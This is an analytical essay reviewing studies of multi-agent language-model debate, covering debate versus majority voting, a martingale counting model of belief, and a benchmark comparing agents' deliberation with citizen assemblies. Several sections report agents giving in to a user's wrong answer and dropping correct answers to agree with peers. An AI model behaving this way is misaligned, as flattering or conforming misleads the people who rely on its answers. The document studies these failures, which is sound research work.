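Wu, Li and Li (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, used puzzles in which agents can check a peer's reasoning step by step. Each character is a knight, who always tells the truth, a knave, who always lies, or a spy, who may do either. In one puzzle with exactly one spy, Rachel claims that she and Violet have the same role, and Violet claims that Rachel is telling the truth. If Rachel is a knight, Violet must be one too. Olivia's claim that exactly one of them is truthful would then be false, so Olivia would be a knave or the spy. A statement by the fourth character, Peter, establishes that Olivia is the knave and Peter is the spy.

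Each agent first independently assigns a role to every character. The agents then discuss one character at a time, and after each discussion every agent can revise its answer for that character. A vote on each character decides the group's solution, with GPT-5 breaking ties. The standard team consists of gpt-5-nano, qwen-turbo and gemini-2.5-flash-lite.

Wu and colleagues varied the number of agents, the mix of models, whether agents saw one another's confidence, the order of discussion, the number of passes through the puzzle's characters, and the size of the puzzle. They tested each configuration on 100 puzzles. Stronger models improved the results, as did a mix of models to a lesser extent, while larger puzzles worsened them. A second pass, a different order and visible confidence each made little difference. The confidence result is consistent with Zhu and colleagues' decision to train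 agents to use confidence scores instead of only displaying them.

Groups completely solved 69 percent of puzzles with four characters, up from 17 percent, and 36 percent of those with eight, up from 3 percent. But none of the six comparisons removes the peers' messages. Going through the puzzle one character at a time could also help an agent working alone, so the peers may account for only part of the gain.

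Agents that began a discussion in a correct majority ended it with the right answer more than 97 percent of the time. Discussions that began with a wrong majority are more informative about deliberation. In those, gemini-2.5-flash reached the right answer in 34 percent of cases and gpt-5-mini in 30 percent. The weaker gemini-2.5-flash-lite did so in less than 4 percent in the standard team. Majorities strongly influenced the agents, but the stronger models could sometimes resist that influence.

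How often debate corrects a wrong majority varies a good deal between experiments. Ferreira and colleagues found that teams of different models overturned 64 percent of wrong first-round majorities, compared with 43 percent for copies of one model. But in *Remember and Reweight* (2026), three debate methods all ended below 10 percent accuracy on economics questions where most of the Qwen3-8B agents had started out wrong. To overturn a wrong majority, a debate probably needs both a good response and agents that can recognise it.

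Wu and colleagues also asked another model, DeepSeek-R1, to rate the soundness of the agents' arguments. Agents that followed highly rated arguments were right more than 90 percent of the time, while those that did not were usually right less than 55 percent. The gap may show that the agents responded to reasons, but sound arguments usually lead to right answers, so an agent that followed one because of its confident tone would also have scored well.

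Sound arguments worked better on some teammates than on others. In the eight-character puzzles, teammates ended up right 80 percent of the time when gpt-5-mini gave a sound argument and 93 percent of the time when the weaker gpt-4.1-mini gave one. gpt-5-mini's teammates were weaker than gpt-4.1-mini's, and Wu and colleagues suspect that weaker models struggle to judge the quality of an argument.

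### What a better answer can show

When a group of agents improves because its members read one another's responses, information has passed between them. That information may be a reason, but an agent can also benefit from a bare answer, a confidence score or a sign that the response came from a stronger model.

Defenders can reply that conformity would not produce this pattern. An agent that leaves a wrong majority for a right minority is not following the majority. Hao and colleagues found more corrections than harmful switches when some peer had the right answer, even after accounting for how many peers supported it. And when every agent starts out wrong, the first round contains no right answer to copy. Defenders can also argue that we judge people in much the same way. If a student reliably accepts valid proofs and rejects invalid ones, we don't ask for further evidence that the student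 is responding to reasons.

The comparison with the student is fair, but few of these experiments include controls that would test for that ability, such as a condition with no peer or one with a bad argument for the same answer. The results so far make it plausible that strong models sometimes respond to reasons on checkable problems, but they don't show how often this happens.

### Questions without a right answer

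The argument is much weaker for the questions that citizen assemblies discuss, such as whether a town should close its main street to cars. Hu and colleagues' theorems apply only when there is a true concept and a correct answer. Without these, no one can say which first response was the good one, or whether the agents' beliefs moved in the right direction. Zhu and colleagues' training has the same limit, because it rewards confidence only by checking it against an answer key. If agents gave more weight to confidence on a question of values, the most certain participants would simply have more influence.

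Part of such a dispute is factual. Agents could correct one another about how many drivers use the street or what happened to shops in similar towns, and the evidence from checkable tasks is relevant to those corrections. They would still have to decide how much a quieter street matters compared with easier deliveries, and residents can disagree about that without anyone being mistaken. Wu and colleagues limit their criteria for effective debate to logical tasks with verifiable answers, and accept that subjective questions may need different ones.

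## The case that debate is mostly voting and pressure to agree

When several agents debate and then vote, the vote alone could explain why the group beats a single agent. Choi, Zhu and Li make this argument in *Debate or Vote*, first with experiments and then with a mathematical model. Other researchers argue that debate often does harm, because agents give up right answers when their peers disagree.

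### Separating the vote from the exchange

Choi and colleagues had five copies of a model answer each question independently and took a majority vote. They compared its accuracy with that of a vote taken after five copies had debated, and the difference measures what the debate added. The table gives accuracy in percent for the standard protocol after two rounds, the length that worked best on average.

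| Task | Qwen2.5-7B: alone | Debate | Vote | Llama 3.1 8B: alone | Debate | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 81.4 | 76.0 | 99.0 | 73.2 | 82.0 | 89.0 |
| School mathematics | 87.1 | 88.7 | 94.0 | 73.9 | 79.3 | 87.3 |
| Medicine | 78.7 | 80.5 | 79.4 | 74.4 | 78.7 | 82.0 |
| Formal logic | 49.1 | 55.6 | 54.0 | 37.9 | 52.4 | 51.6 |
| Sentence completion | 78.8 | 80.3 | 80.3 | 62.7 | 67.7 | 69.3 |
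| Common-sense questions | 81.5 | 85.7 | 83.0 | 67.7 | 72.7 | 78.0 |
| Picking the better chatbot reply | 47.7 | 49.7 | 48.7 | 44.4 | 52.3 | 49.7 |
| Average | 72.1 | 73.8 | 76.9 | 62.0 | 69.3 | 72.4 |

On average, voting improved on a single agent by more than debate did, and longer debates did worse. After five rounds, debate averaged 70.5 percent for Qwen and 67.6 percent for Llama. With Llama, voting did better than debate on five of the seven tasks. With Qwen, voting's lead came entirely from the two mathematical tasks, and debate was level or slightly ahead on the other five.

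Strangely, five debating Qwen agents did worse at arithmetic than one agent alone, possibly because of a length limit. Choi and colleagues capped each response at 512 tokens and asked for the final answer at the end, so an agent that discussed its peers' working at length could have run out of tokens before answering. Length limits also distorted the first runs by Ferreira and colleagues.

The scoring method can also favour debate. Choi and colleagues told agents to write their final answer in a fixed format. When they instead extracted answers with Du and colleagues' rules, Qwen's score on school mathematics dropped to 67.0 percent for voting and 75.3 percent for debate, which put debate ahead of voting instead of behind it. Those rules missed many correct answers, but apparently fewer after agents had read one another's responses. Some of debate's early advantage over voting may therefore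 have come from tidier formatting.

Debate and voting also performed about equally with stronger models. When Choi and colleagues tested three GPT-4 agents on four tasks, two rounds of debate scored within one percentage point of voting on every task.

They also tested how well agents with different personas do if they vote without talking, a question the ChatEval experiments had left open. On 272 medical questions, a panel that included a doctor, a psychologist and a programmer scored 82.4 percent by voting and 84.2 percent by debating, a difference of five questions. On school mathematics, a panel with a mathematician, a lawyer and an economist scored 93.7 percent by voting and 80.3 percent by debating.

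### Beliefs as counts

Choi and colleagues explain these results with a model in which an agent's belief is a set of counts, one for each possible answer. Suppose an agent has 6 counts for the right answer and 4 for the wrong one. Its belief in the right answer is 6/10, and it gives that answer with probability 0.6. Each time it reads a peer's answer, it adds one count for that answer. (In the full model, the agent first draws a set of probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution centred on these proportions, then draws its answer from those probabilities. The overall chance of each answer is the same.)

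If the peer is an identical copy, it is also right with probability 0.6. A right answer from the peer raises the agent's belief to 7/11, or about 0.64, and a wrong one lowers it to 6/11, or about 0.55. The expected new belief is

$$0.6 \times \frac{7}{11} + 0.4 \times \frac{6}{11} = \frac{6.6}{11} = 0.6$$

The possible gain is smaller than the possible loss but more likely, and the two cancel exactly. More generally, let $p$ be the agent's belief, $S$ its total number of counts, and $n$ the number of answers it reads. If those answers are right with average probability $\bar q$, the expected new belief is

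$$\mathbb{E}[p'] = \frac{Sp + n\bar q}{S + n}$$

This equals $p$ whenever $\bar q = p$. A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value is always its current value. If an agent's belief is a martingale, extra rounds of debate do not improve it on average.

The result depends on a symmetry assumption, $\bar q = p$: the answers an agent reads are on average as likely to be right as its own. Choi and colleagues prove that this holds for identical agents that all read one another. In the example, the agent's expected belief would rise to 0.62 if the peer were right 80 percent of the time and fall to 0.58 if the peer were right 40 percent of the time.

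In a group of unequal agents, the weaker ones therefore gain and the stronger ones lose. Suppose one agent starts with 8 counts for the correct answer and 2 for an incorrect one, another starts with 4 and 6, and each updates on both agents' answers. The first agent's expected belief in the correct answer falls from 0.8 to 0.77 and the second's rises from 0.4 to 0.43, so their average stays at 0.6. Choi and colleagues show that this average is a martingale if all agents read one another and start with the same total number of counts.

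The model also explains why voting can beat debate when debate leaves average accuracy unchanged. Debate makes the agents' answers more alike, which leaves fewer independent errors for the vote to cancel. If the agents always ended in agreement, the final vote would be no better than a single agent's answer.

However, the model includes agents' answers but not their reasons. A peer that gives a valid proof adds one count, the same as a peer that guesses. Because the theorem assumes that agents ignore reasons, it can't show that they do. The case depends on whether real agents behave as the model predicts.

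In some experiments, debate barely changes the agents' average accuracy. On formal logic questions, Choi and colleagues ran the next round of a debate five times from the same starting point and compared average accuracy before and after. Across two models and three rounds, average accuracy changed by at most 2.3 points. It also stayed nearly flat over five rounds on most of the tasks tested with Qwen.

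But these round-by-round figures appear to begin after the first exchange, and on some tasks accuracy had already changed a lot by then. A single Qwen agent got 81 percent of the arithmetic problems right, while the average agent after the first exchange got 54 percent. In formal logic, average accuracy fell from 49 to 40 percent over the next four rounds. If the length limit doesn't explain these losses, the agents did worse than neutral counting would predict.

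Choi and colleagues used the model to suggest improving debate by making agents follow the majority more often, since a majority is usually more accurate than a typical agent. In one version, an agent that agreed with the previous round's majority kept its answer. In another, each agent had a 30 percent chance of adopting the majority's answer. Both raised Qwen's average accuracy after two rounds from about 73 to 76 percent, just short of the 77 percent it got by voting without debate.

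### When discussion lowers accuracy

Wynn and colleagues found that debate often made groups worse. They formed ten different groups of three agents from GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and compared a vote on the first answers with a vote after two rounds of debate. Each test used 100 questions and five repetitions. Accuracy fell in 21 of 30 comparisons:

| Task | Groups that got worse | Largest fall (points) | Largest gain (points) |
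|---|---|---|---|
| Common-sense questions | 10 of 10 | 8.0 | none |
| Exam questions | 7 of 10 | 12.0 | 5.6 |
| School mathematics | 4 of 10 | 6.8 | 4.4 |

The 12-point loss, from 40 to 28 percent, was in a group of one Llama and two Mistral agents. Every group that lost more than 6 points included Mistral, the weakest of the three models. A group of three GPT-4o-mini agents changed by less than a point on each task, within the margin of error.

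The counting model would predict some of the losses in mixed groups, since strong agents give weight to weaker peers. But three Mistral agents together also fell to 24 percent on the exam questions, from the 34 percent that a single Mistral agent scored alone. The counting model can't easily explain that loss, because identical agents should on average stay as accurate as they were.

Wynn and colleagues also tracked individual answers and found that more changed from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Agents were most likely to abandon a right answer when no peer shared it. This is consistent with conformity, but a question that only one agent gets right is probably hard, so that agent's answer might have been unstable anyway. Bertalanič and Fortuna point out that this study and similar ones lack controls to separate the effect of what peers wrote from the effect of the prompt's structure.

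If agents were sacrificing accuracy for agreement, a reward for accuracy might help. Wynn and colleagues told agents to maximise a payoff of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This did not reduce harmful changes, and in many cases made them more common. The agents may not have known which answer was right, or the instruction may have been too weak to change how they treated disagreement.

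Models' tendency to agree with their peers may come largely from learning to predict human text, rather than from training on human feedback, which is a common explanation. In *Not Just RLHF*, Kumarappan and Mujoo compared tuned models with base models, which have not had feedback training, in four model families. Both kinds replaced right answers with wrong ones in the same pattern, and the later training partly reduced the problem. These errors occurred in 44 to 98 percent of cases, depending on the conditions, and one of the two input features that drove them was how strongly peers agreed.

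### Deference to a mistaken user

Agents can also defer to the person asking the question. In *Too Polite to Disagree*, Kasprova, Parulekar and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when such agents talk to one another. In their experiment, a user asserts a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. Six Qwen and Llama models, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, each judge whether the user is correct. They then see one another's latest verdicts and judge again, over five rounds. Each verdict is a single word, so the agents exchange no reasons, and no agent sees its own previous verdict.

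In one measure, Kasprova and colleagues checked how often a model endorsed the user's answer to questions on which it had chosen a different answer when asked neutrally. Most models rarely did this on most subjects. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model did it most, across several subjects, while the 32-billion-parameter version almost never did.

In the group discussions, accuracy fell over the rounds. An agent that gives in to the user adds a vote for the user's answer, and its peers see the vote but not the reason for it. When Kasprova and colleagues labelled each peer from "least sycophantic" to "very sycophantic", based on its past behaviour, the final majority was right 10.5 points more often. The same labels raised accuracy by 14 points on 15 new subjects.

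The agents seem to have made some use of what they learned about particular peers. They could also have improved just by becoming more suspicious of users, since the user was always wrong and the labels came with an explanation that peers had endorsed users' incorrect claims. But labels assigned at random, with the same explanation, generally reduced deference by less. The agents gave some votes less weight than others, which improves on counting votes equally but still doesn't involve weighing reasons.

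### Choosing among finished answers

Kaushal and Singh (2026) report an even more lopsided result in *DeliberationBench*. Five small models each draft answers to 270 questions, and they compare four methods for choosing the best draft. In the baseline, called "best single", GPT-4o reads all five drafts and picks one. Despite the name, it can pick a different model's draft for each question.

| Method | How it chooses a draft | Win rate |
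|---|---|---|
| Best single | GPT-4o reads all five and picks one | 82.5% |
| Debate | An agent defends each draft, then GPT-4o picks one | 13.8% |
| Blind ranking | GPT-4o-mini ranks the drafts | 3.2% |
| Rubric | GPT-4o-mini scores the drafts on several criteria | 0.6% |

Debate also used about 2.5 times as many tokens as the baseline. But these results are weak evidence about peer debate, because the defenders argue for assigned drafts, as in debate before a judge, and no agent revises its answer.

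GPT-4o also decided which method had won, which gave the baseline an advantage because GPT-4o had picked the baseline's draft. This doesn't explain the whole result, since Claude 3.5 Haiku agreed with 78 percent of the verdicts in the baseline's favour. The lowest win rates may partly reflect how Kaushal and Singh counted ties. If all methods chose from the same five drafts, even a random choice would match the baseline's about one time in five. Still, the experiment suggests that GPT-4o chose no better after hearing each draft defended than after just reading the drafts.

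### Breaking the symmetry

Defenders of debate can accept the martingale theorem and reject its assumptions. One way to break the symmetry is to count confident answers more heavily, as in the confidence-weighted debates of Zhu and colleagues. Suppose that, in the earlier example, the peer's answer adds a full count when it is right but only half a count when it is wrong, because the peer is then less confident. The agent's expected belief becomes

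$$0.6 \times \frac{7}{11} + 0.4 \times \frac{6}{10.5} \approx 0.61$$

The belief now tends to rise. If the two weights were swapped, so that the peer was more confident when wrong, the belief would fall to 0.59. Zhu and colleagues trained agents to report accurate confidence. When ordinary and confidence-weighted debates started from the same first answers, these agents corrected more wrong answers and kept more right ones.

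This refutes the claim that debate can never beat an ordinary vote. It is weaker evidence against the claim that debate is a kind of voting, because a confidence score only changes how much a vote counts. Zhu and colleagues compared their method with an ordinary vote, but a confidence-weighted vote on the first answers, without any discussion, might have produced some of the same gain.

Confidence can also limit the power of a majority. In the model behind *Remember and Reweight*, five peers whose responses are each weighted at 0.4 have only as much influence as two at full weight. This makes it easier for a minority to hold out, which helps only if the minority is more likely to be right.

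*Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) proposes a change that comes closer to reasoning. After reading the debate, each agent forms a private critique of it, which adds to its counts alongside its peers' answers. Suppose the critique adds one count and favours the right answer 80 percent of the time. An agent that starts with counts of 6 and 4 and reads one equally accurate peer now has an expected belief of

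$$\frac{6 + 0.6 + 0.8}{12} \approx 0.62$$

The peer's vote still doesn't change the agent's belief on average, so the whole gain comes from the agent's own judgment of the critique. The gain shrinks as counts build up. With starting counts of 60 and 40, the same critique would raise the expected belief only from 0.6 to 0.602. The theory doesn't establish that ordinary agents can judge critiques this well, and the study trained its agents to produce better critiques.

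Some models may become more accurate through debate without special training. *When Debate Helps* (2026) uses the martingale as a baseline for testing real debates. Debates among Qwen2.5-3B agents looked neutral and gained little over a vote, while agents built on the newer Qwen3-4B became more accurate across rounds. Most of the evidence for neutrality comes from small models released in 2024, so the finding may not hold for current models.

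### Gains and losses that cancel

Average accuracy can stay the same because new mistakes cancel out corrections, and the agents may have had good reasons for those corrections. A count of harmful changes can also mislead. Suppose 80 of 100 agents start out right, and debate talks 10 percent of them out of their answer but corrects 30 percent of the 20 that start out wrong. That produces eight harmful changes and only six corrections, even though the wrong agents were three times as likely to change their minds.

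Choi and colleagues estimated how much debate could gain if it never lost a right answer, using the answer key to lock each agent's answer as soon as it was right. After five rounds, Qwen averaged 83 percent with locking, compared with 71 percent in ordinary debate. On the task of picking the better of two chatbot replies, locking raised accuracy from about 51 percent to 60 percent. These gains suggest that ordinary debates lose many right answers, but they overstate how many corrections came from peers, because an agent that guessed again in every round and kept its first right answer would also improve.

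The cancellation of gains and losses is therefore a good objection to the claim that agents never respond to reasons, but it doesn't show that they do. Agents that changed their answers at random could also produce equal numbers of each. Distinguishing random changes from responses to reasons requires both a no-peer control and a comparison between good and bad arguments.

The counting model can also apply to questions without a right answer, because the algebra is the same for any option. Suppose support within a group of agents for closing a town's main street to cars averages 60 percent. If the agents only count one another's answers, hold their initial views equally firmly and all read one another, average support across many repeated debates should stay at 60 percent, even if each debate ends in unanimity. A consistent shift towards one side would mean that something besides counting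 affected the result, perhaps the better argument or a leaning that the agents share because they run on the same model.

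## The case that agents sound deliberative without reasoning together

When agents discuss whether to close a town's main street to cars, there is no answer key for judging how well they did. Flechtner argues that the transcript gives a misleading impression. It will probably look good, since the agents give reasons, acknowledge objections and stay polite. Flechtner calls the result "procedurally excellent but epistemically shallow", because on questions that real citizen assemblies had discussed, groups of agents talked roughly as well as people do but made less progress towards meta-consensus.

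### Why a good discussion is not enough

Flechtner doubts that success on checkable tasks carries over to disputes about values. A group of agents can solve a math problem by finding one agent's good answer and improving it, but on climate policy or medical ethics it has to work out how each of many competing considerations bears on the choice. Much of the recent progress in reasoning comes from training that rewards models for answers a program can check, and Flechtner cites researchers in that field who consider extending it to open-ended questions an unsolved problem.

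The next premise is that good manners are not evidence of joint reasoning. People can justify their claims and respect one another without learning anything. Flechtner cites studies of human forums in which the quality of the process did not match the quality of the result. Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) found a similar mismatch when language models facilitated discussions among people. Participants preferred these facilitators mainly because they seemed inclusive, but neither surveys nor transcripts showed that participation had become more equal.

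Flechtner also argues that deliberation needs real differences among participants. If everyone starts with nearly the same view, agreement is no achievement. Organisers of citizen assemblies create variety by selecting participants at random from different parts of the population. Copies of one language model have no such variety, and even models from different companies learn from much of the same text.

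These premises lead to a three-part test of process, outcome and diversity. A system that fails any part cannot be said to deliberate. Passing all three would be evidence of deliberation but not proof, because a model might give the right pattern of survey answers without the reasoning that normally produces it.

### Scoring how participants talk

The standard measure of process is the Discourse Quality Index, which political scientists developed for parliamentary debates. *Automatic generation of DRI Statements* (Flechtner, 2025) lists its five dimensions: participation, the level of justification, the content of the justification, respect, and constructive politics. A speaker would score well by explaining why a proposal serves the common good, taking an opponent's objection seriously, and suggesting a compromise. Trained people have to score the debates, a process Liu (2026) describes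 as slow, costly, and inconsistent across research teams.

AQuA automates this work. It uses a language model with small add-on modules, called adapters, each trained to score one feature of a contribution, such as justification, respect or storytelling. It then weights each score by how closely the feature correlates with experts' judgments of quality and combines them into one number.

Neither measure checks whether a reason changed anyone's view or whether a speaker's preferred policy follows from the reasons given, so even a series of monologues could score well on justification. Other process measures use changes of stance instead. In people, careful justification takes effort and may be a sign of engagement. A language model produces it easily, so the same score is weaker evidence of engagement.

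The quality of a discussion and its outcome can diverge, but in human groups they are still related. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) linked the statements of 617 people in 116 groups to surveys of their opinions. Support for a position during discussion predicted how the group's opinion later shifted, and the link was stronger when the statements were well justified. Novel arguments had no such effect.

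### Scoring how reasons fit choices

Meta-consensus, as Flechtner explains, is agreement on which values are legitimate, which beliefs are credible and which options deserve consideration. Two residents might agree that quiet streets and easy deliveries both matter, that a traffic forecast is credible, and that a weekend closure is worth considering. They could still vote differently because one cares more about deliveries.

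The Deliberative Reason Index measures a consequence of such a shared understanding. If a group has one, any two members should agree on how to rank the options about as much as they agree on how to weigh the considerations. The index requires no judgment about which option is best.

Niemeyer and colleagues illustrate it with a citizens' jury on the Bloomfield Track, a road through the Daintree rainforest in Australia. Twelve citizens rated statements about the issue, such as whether erosion from the track was permanently damaging coral reefs. They also ranked five options, from sealing the road with bitumen to closing it. At the start they agreed much more on the statements than on the options, which Niemeyer and colleagues attribute to misleading claims by both environmental and development interests. Over four days the index rose from −0.07 to 0.49.

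To calculate the index, researchers take every pair of participants and compute two Spearman correlations. Each runs from 1, when two people put the items in the same order, to −1, when their orders are reversed. Let $c_{ij}$ be the correlation between two people's ratings of the considerations, $p_{ij}$ the correlation between their rankings of the options, and $n_p$ the number of pairs. In Flechtner's version, the group's index is

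$$\text{DRI} = 1 - \frac{2}{n_p}\sum_{\text{pairs}} |c_{ij} - p_{ij}|$$

Take a group of three people:

| Pair | Agreement on considerations | Agreement on preferences | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Ana and Carla | 0.7 | −0.1 | 0.8 |
| Ben and Carla | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The gaps add up to 1.2, so the index is

$$1 - \frac{2}{3} \times 1.2 = 0.2$$

Ana and Carla lower the index most, because they seem to see the issue alike but want different things done about it. Suppose discussion reveals that they value quite different things, and their agreement on considerations falls to 0.1 while the other figures stay the same. Their gap shrinks to 0.2 and the index rises to 0.6. The group now agrees less, but its disagreement about the options makes more sense.

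Conformity would usually lower the index, because people who adopt the majority's preferred option without changing their view of the considerations have preferences that no longer match their reasons. Niemeyer and colleagues acknowledge that people who conformed in both their preferences and their view of the considerations would raise it. They argue against this explanation for their forums because participants answered in private and pairs who continued to disagree also became more consistent. This explanation is harder to dismiss for agents, which can take both their ratings and their rankings from a transcript in their prompt.

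### A problem with the scale

Flechtner states that the index runs from −1 to 1, but the formula allows lower scores. Two correlations can differ by as much as 2, so a group of two could score −3. Five agents that rated every consideration identically but split three to two between exactly opposite rankings would score −1.4. Removing the factor of 2 would guarantee the stated range.

Niemeyer and colleagues plot each pair's two correlations against each other and measure the distance from the diagonal, where the correlations are equal. That distance is the gap divided by $\sqrt{2}$, so both versions of the index use the same quantity. Niemeyer and colleagues report that random answers give an index near 0 and that most groups fall between 0 and 1. Flechtner's formula gives a roughly similar result for random answers. When two people rank five options at random, the correlation between their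 rankings has an average size of 0.42, and if their ratings of the considerations are uncorrelated, the formula gives an index of 0.16.

The error in the stated range has little effect on the main comparison, because rescaling the formula would change the gains of agents and people by the same factor. Comparisons between studies are riskier, because *deliberr*, a software package for calculating the index (Kreia Umbelino and Veri, 2026), offers both an original and an adjusted formula. Scores are also strictly comparable only when participants answer the same survey, as Flechtner's agents and the citizens did.

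### What the benchmark found

Flechtner ran groups of five agents on 12 topics from real citizen assemblies. The agents used five of the leading models in late 2025: Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1, Kimi K2 Thinking, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. The study tested 11 configurations, which included different reasoning settings and two groups that mixed model families. The agents spoke in random order for two rounds, saw the full transcript, and completed the survey before and after the discussion.

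Some groups had only a basic instruction to deliberate. Others had a detailed instruction to aim for a shared understanding, consider other perspectives and avoid "premature consensus". A third set answered the survey twice with no discussion in between, to show how much answers change without it. Repeating every combination five times gave 1,980 runs. *Can LLMs deliberate?*, which introduces the simulation software, calls all of these runs deliberations, but the agents talked in only 1,320 of them.

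| Measure | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Discourse quality (AQuA, 0 to 4) | 2.94 | 2.98 |
| Gain in the Deliberative Reason Index | 0.029 | 0.099 |
| Diversity before discussion | 6.5 to 6.6 | 18.8 |
| Diversity after discussion | 6.8 to 6.9 | 17.6 |

The agents' gain in the table compares groups given the detailed instruction with groups that had no discussion. It means the average gap between agreement on considerations and agreement on preferences narrowed by about 0.015, compared with about 0.05 in human assemblies. With the basic instruction, the agents' gain was smaller and could easily have been due to chance.

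The average gain of 0.029 over all 12 topics appears to remain statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, while the effects on individual topics do not. *Can LLMs deliberate?* gives the gain a p-value of 0.005, Flechtner gives it a corrected value of 0.015, and both say that the result does not survive correction at the level of topics. The Holm correction raises p-values when researchers run several tests. It multiplies the smallest by the number of tests, so 0.005 would become 0.015 if there were three. The reports are consistent if the corrected value applies to the average gain and the statement about topics refers to separate tests of each topic. Flechtner's discussion of the study's limitations supports this reading.

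Even the agents' average gain might not appear on a new set of topics. When Flechtner allowed for variation between topics, the plausible range for that gain was −0.004 to 0.076, which overlaps with the range for people, 0.026 to 0.196. The evidence suggests that agents gain less than people, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

The finding that agents and people have equal discourse quality is also uncertain. The corrected p-value for the difference is 0.052, just above the usual threshold of 0.05, and narrowly missing significance is not evidence that the two groups are the same. However, a difference of 0.04 on a five-point scale would hardly matter even if it were real.

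Flechtner finds that agents gained most, about 0.24, when discussing whether to replace a bridge in Fremantle, Australia. Their scores fell on Swiss health care reform and on begging in the Swedish city of Uppsala. Flechtner concludes that discussion helps agents with practical local questions but fails where values conflict. Human results offer some support. Niemeyer and colleagues report gains of 0.19 and 0.24 in two Uppsala forums, but only 0.13 in Fremantle, where the agents did better than people.

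But the Fremantle question was also about values. One persona that Flechtner later built from participants' answers calls changing the bridge "an act of cultural erasure". Since none of the individual results remains statistically significant after correction, the contrast between practical and ethical topics is best treated as a hypothesis.

The transcripts fit Flechtner's general diagnosis better. Agents acknowledged one another, listed balanced considerations and built elaborate policy proposals together. They rarely defended incompatible positions or challenged another agent's basic view of the issue. Apparent disagreement was usually several agents developing different parts of one position. A Swiss research project, ZDA's *Triage against the Machine*, distinguishes identifying the relevant reasons from integrating them into a decision. Agents that list considerations without having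 to choose between them have only identified reasons, which is the easier step.

### How different the agents were

To measure diversity, Flechtner turned each participant's survey answers into a list of standardised numbers and averaged the distance between every pair:

$$D = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\lVert x_i - x_j\rVert$$

Here $x_i$ is participant $i$'s list of answers and $n$ is the number of participants. The distances are mainly useful for comparisons on the same survey. Agent groups started with about a third as much diversity as human groups.

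The experiment's settings probably lowered this figure. Flechtner gave all five agents the same instructions and used a temperature of zero, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. Suppose a model would support closing the main street in 60 of 100 samples. At temperature zero, it will tend to give its most likely answer every time, so five copies would all support closure and the answers given in the other 40 samples would not appear. It is therefore more surprising that the agents differed at all than that they differed less than people.

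Mixed groups provide a partial check because their agents came from different model families. Their starting diversity was about 9.5, half the human level. This suggests that leading models share many views, although each agent was still giving its model's most likely answer. Raising the temperature would test how much the settings had reduced variety.

Flechtner emphasizes that diversity fell by about 6 percent in human assemblies but rose by 4 to 6 percent in groups of agents, and describes this as reversing the human pattern of combining views into a shared understanding.

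This is the weakest part of the evidence on diversity. Agents that start out nearly identical can hardly move closer together, but small differences in what they say or when they speak can move them apart. Human deliberation doesn't always reduce differences either. In *Beyond Polarization*, groups that deliberated converged on some issues and diverged on others, while the control groups consistently converged. So convergence is a poor sign of deliberation, and meta-consensus doesn't require it.

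Low diversity may also affect the outcome score. Agents that agree on almost everything have small gaps between considerations and preferences, so they start with a high index and have little room to improve. A small gain could mean that the group had few disagreements to work through. Researchers need to give agents different perspectives to test whether they can integrate them.

### Personas built from citizens' answers

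Flechtner tried this in a pilot study of 60 runs, with two models and three topics: the Fremantle bridge, Swiss health care and Australian energy policy. For each topic, a clustering algorithm sorted real participants into five groups by how they had rated the considerations before deliberating. A language model then described each group's viewpoint in six to eight sentences, without mentioning age, occupation or other personal traits. A second model had to infer from the description which considerations the group cared about, and if it failed, the first model rewrote the text. Each discussion included all five viewpoints.

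Starting diversity rose from about 7.5 to 27.7, well above the human level, partly because small groups of citizens had the same representation as large ones. In the energy assembly, the algorithm had divided 29 people into groups of 14, 10, 2, 2 and 1, so three of the five agents represented a total of five people.

The added diversity did not improve the outcome. The index changed by −0.058, which was not significantly different from zero. Flechtner then looked separately at the two kinds of agreement:

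| Change after discussion | Persona agents | People, same topics |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on considerations | +0.066 | +0.077 |
| Agreement on preferences | −0.008 | +0.104 |

The agents' agreement on considerations increased almost as much as people's did, but their agreement on preferences did not change. Flechtner concludes that agents tend to adjust their considerations to fit their preferences, the opposite of what people do. The figures don't establish this, because they show only that the agents' ratings of considerations moved closer together, not that the ratings moved to fit the agents' preference rankings. Flechtner calls the pattern an "inversion", which overstates the contrast, since people changed on both measures.

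The persona prompts offer a simpler explanation. Flechtner grouped the citizens by considerations alone so that agents would work out their own preferences. But the model that wrote the descriptions was told to say which policies each viewpoint would support or oppose. The nuclear power persona, for example, supports public investment in reactors. The agents then had to adopt their viewpoint "consistently" in both the survey and the discussion. An agent whose prompt lists the policies it favours and tells it to be consistent has little reason to change its ranking.

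The pilot weakens the explanation that agents fail to gain from debate only because they start out too similar. These groups had plenty to disagree about and still did not connect their reasons to their choices more consistently. But the pilot can't show whether the agents were unable to integrate perspectives or were following the persona prompt. A better version would describe only the considerations and tell agents that they may change their minds.

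### Testing models one at a time

Flechtner also draws on a 2025 study in which Gustavo Kreia Umbelino and Francesco Veri gave the survey to 54 language models and compared their answers with those of 526 people who had taken part in 24 deliberations. The models scored 0.18 on average and the people 0.34, and the people scored higher in 19 of the 24 cases. Newer models and those with reasoning enabled did not consistently score higher than the rest.

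Results varied considerably between models. People consistently outperformed 23 of the 54, but the other 31 did about as well as people across the cases, which is a much better result than the overall average suggests.

The comparison also favoured the people, who answered after deliberating, whereas the models saw no record of the discussions. Niemeyer and colleagues found that taking part in a forum raised the index by 0.113 on average. If these 526 people gained a similar amount, they would have started at about 0.23, not far above the models. Each model's score also depended on how well its answers fitted those of the people in that case, so a citizen who had missed the assembly might have scored poorly too.

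This study is better evidence about a different use of language models, speaking for people who are absent from a discussion. A model that doesn't connect considerations to choices as the participants do is a doubtful substitute for one of them, but it might still respond to their reasons if given them.

### How fair the comparison with people is

The agents in the benchmark had two turns each, so a discussion contained ten contributions. The human forums that Niemeyer and colleagues studied lasted one to four days, and some assemblies take much longer. Flechtner describes a Swiss assembly on health costs that met for three weekends and four online evenings between November 2024 and March 2025. Their participants have time to ask questions, reconsider overnight and return to an objection.

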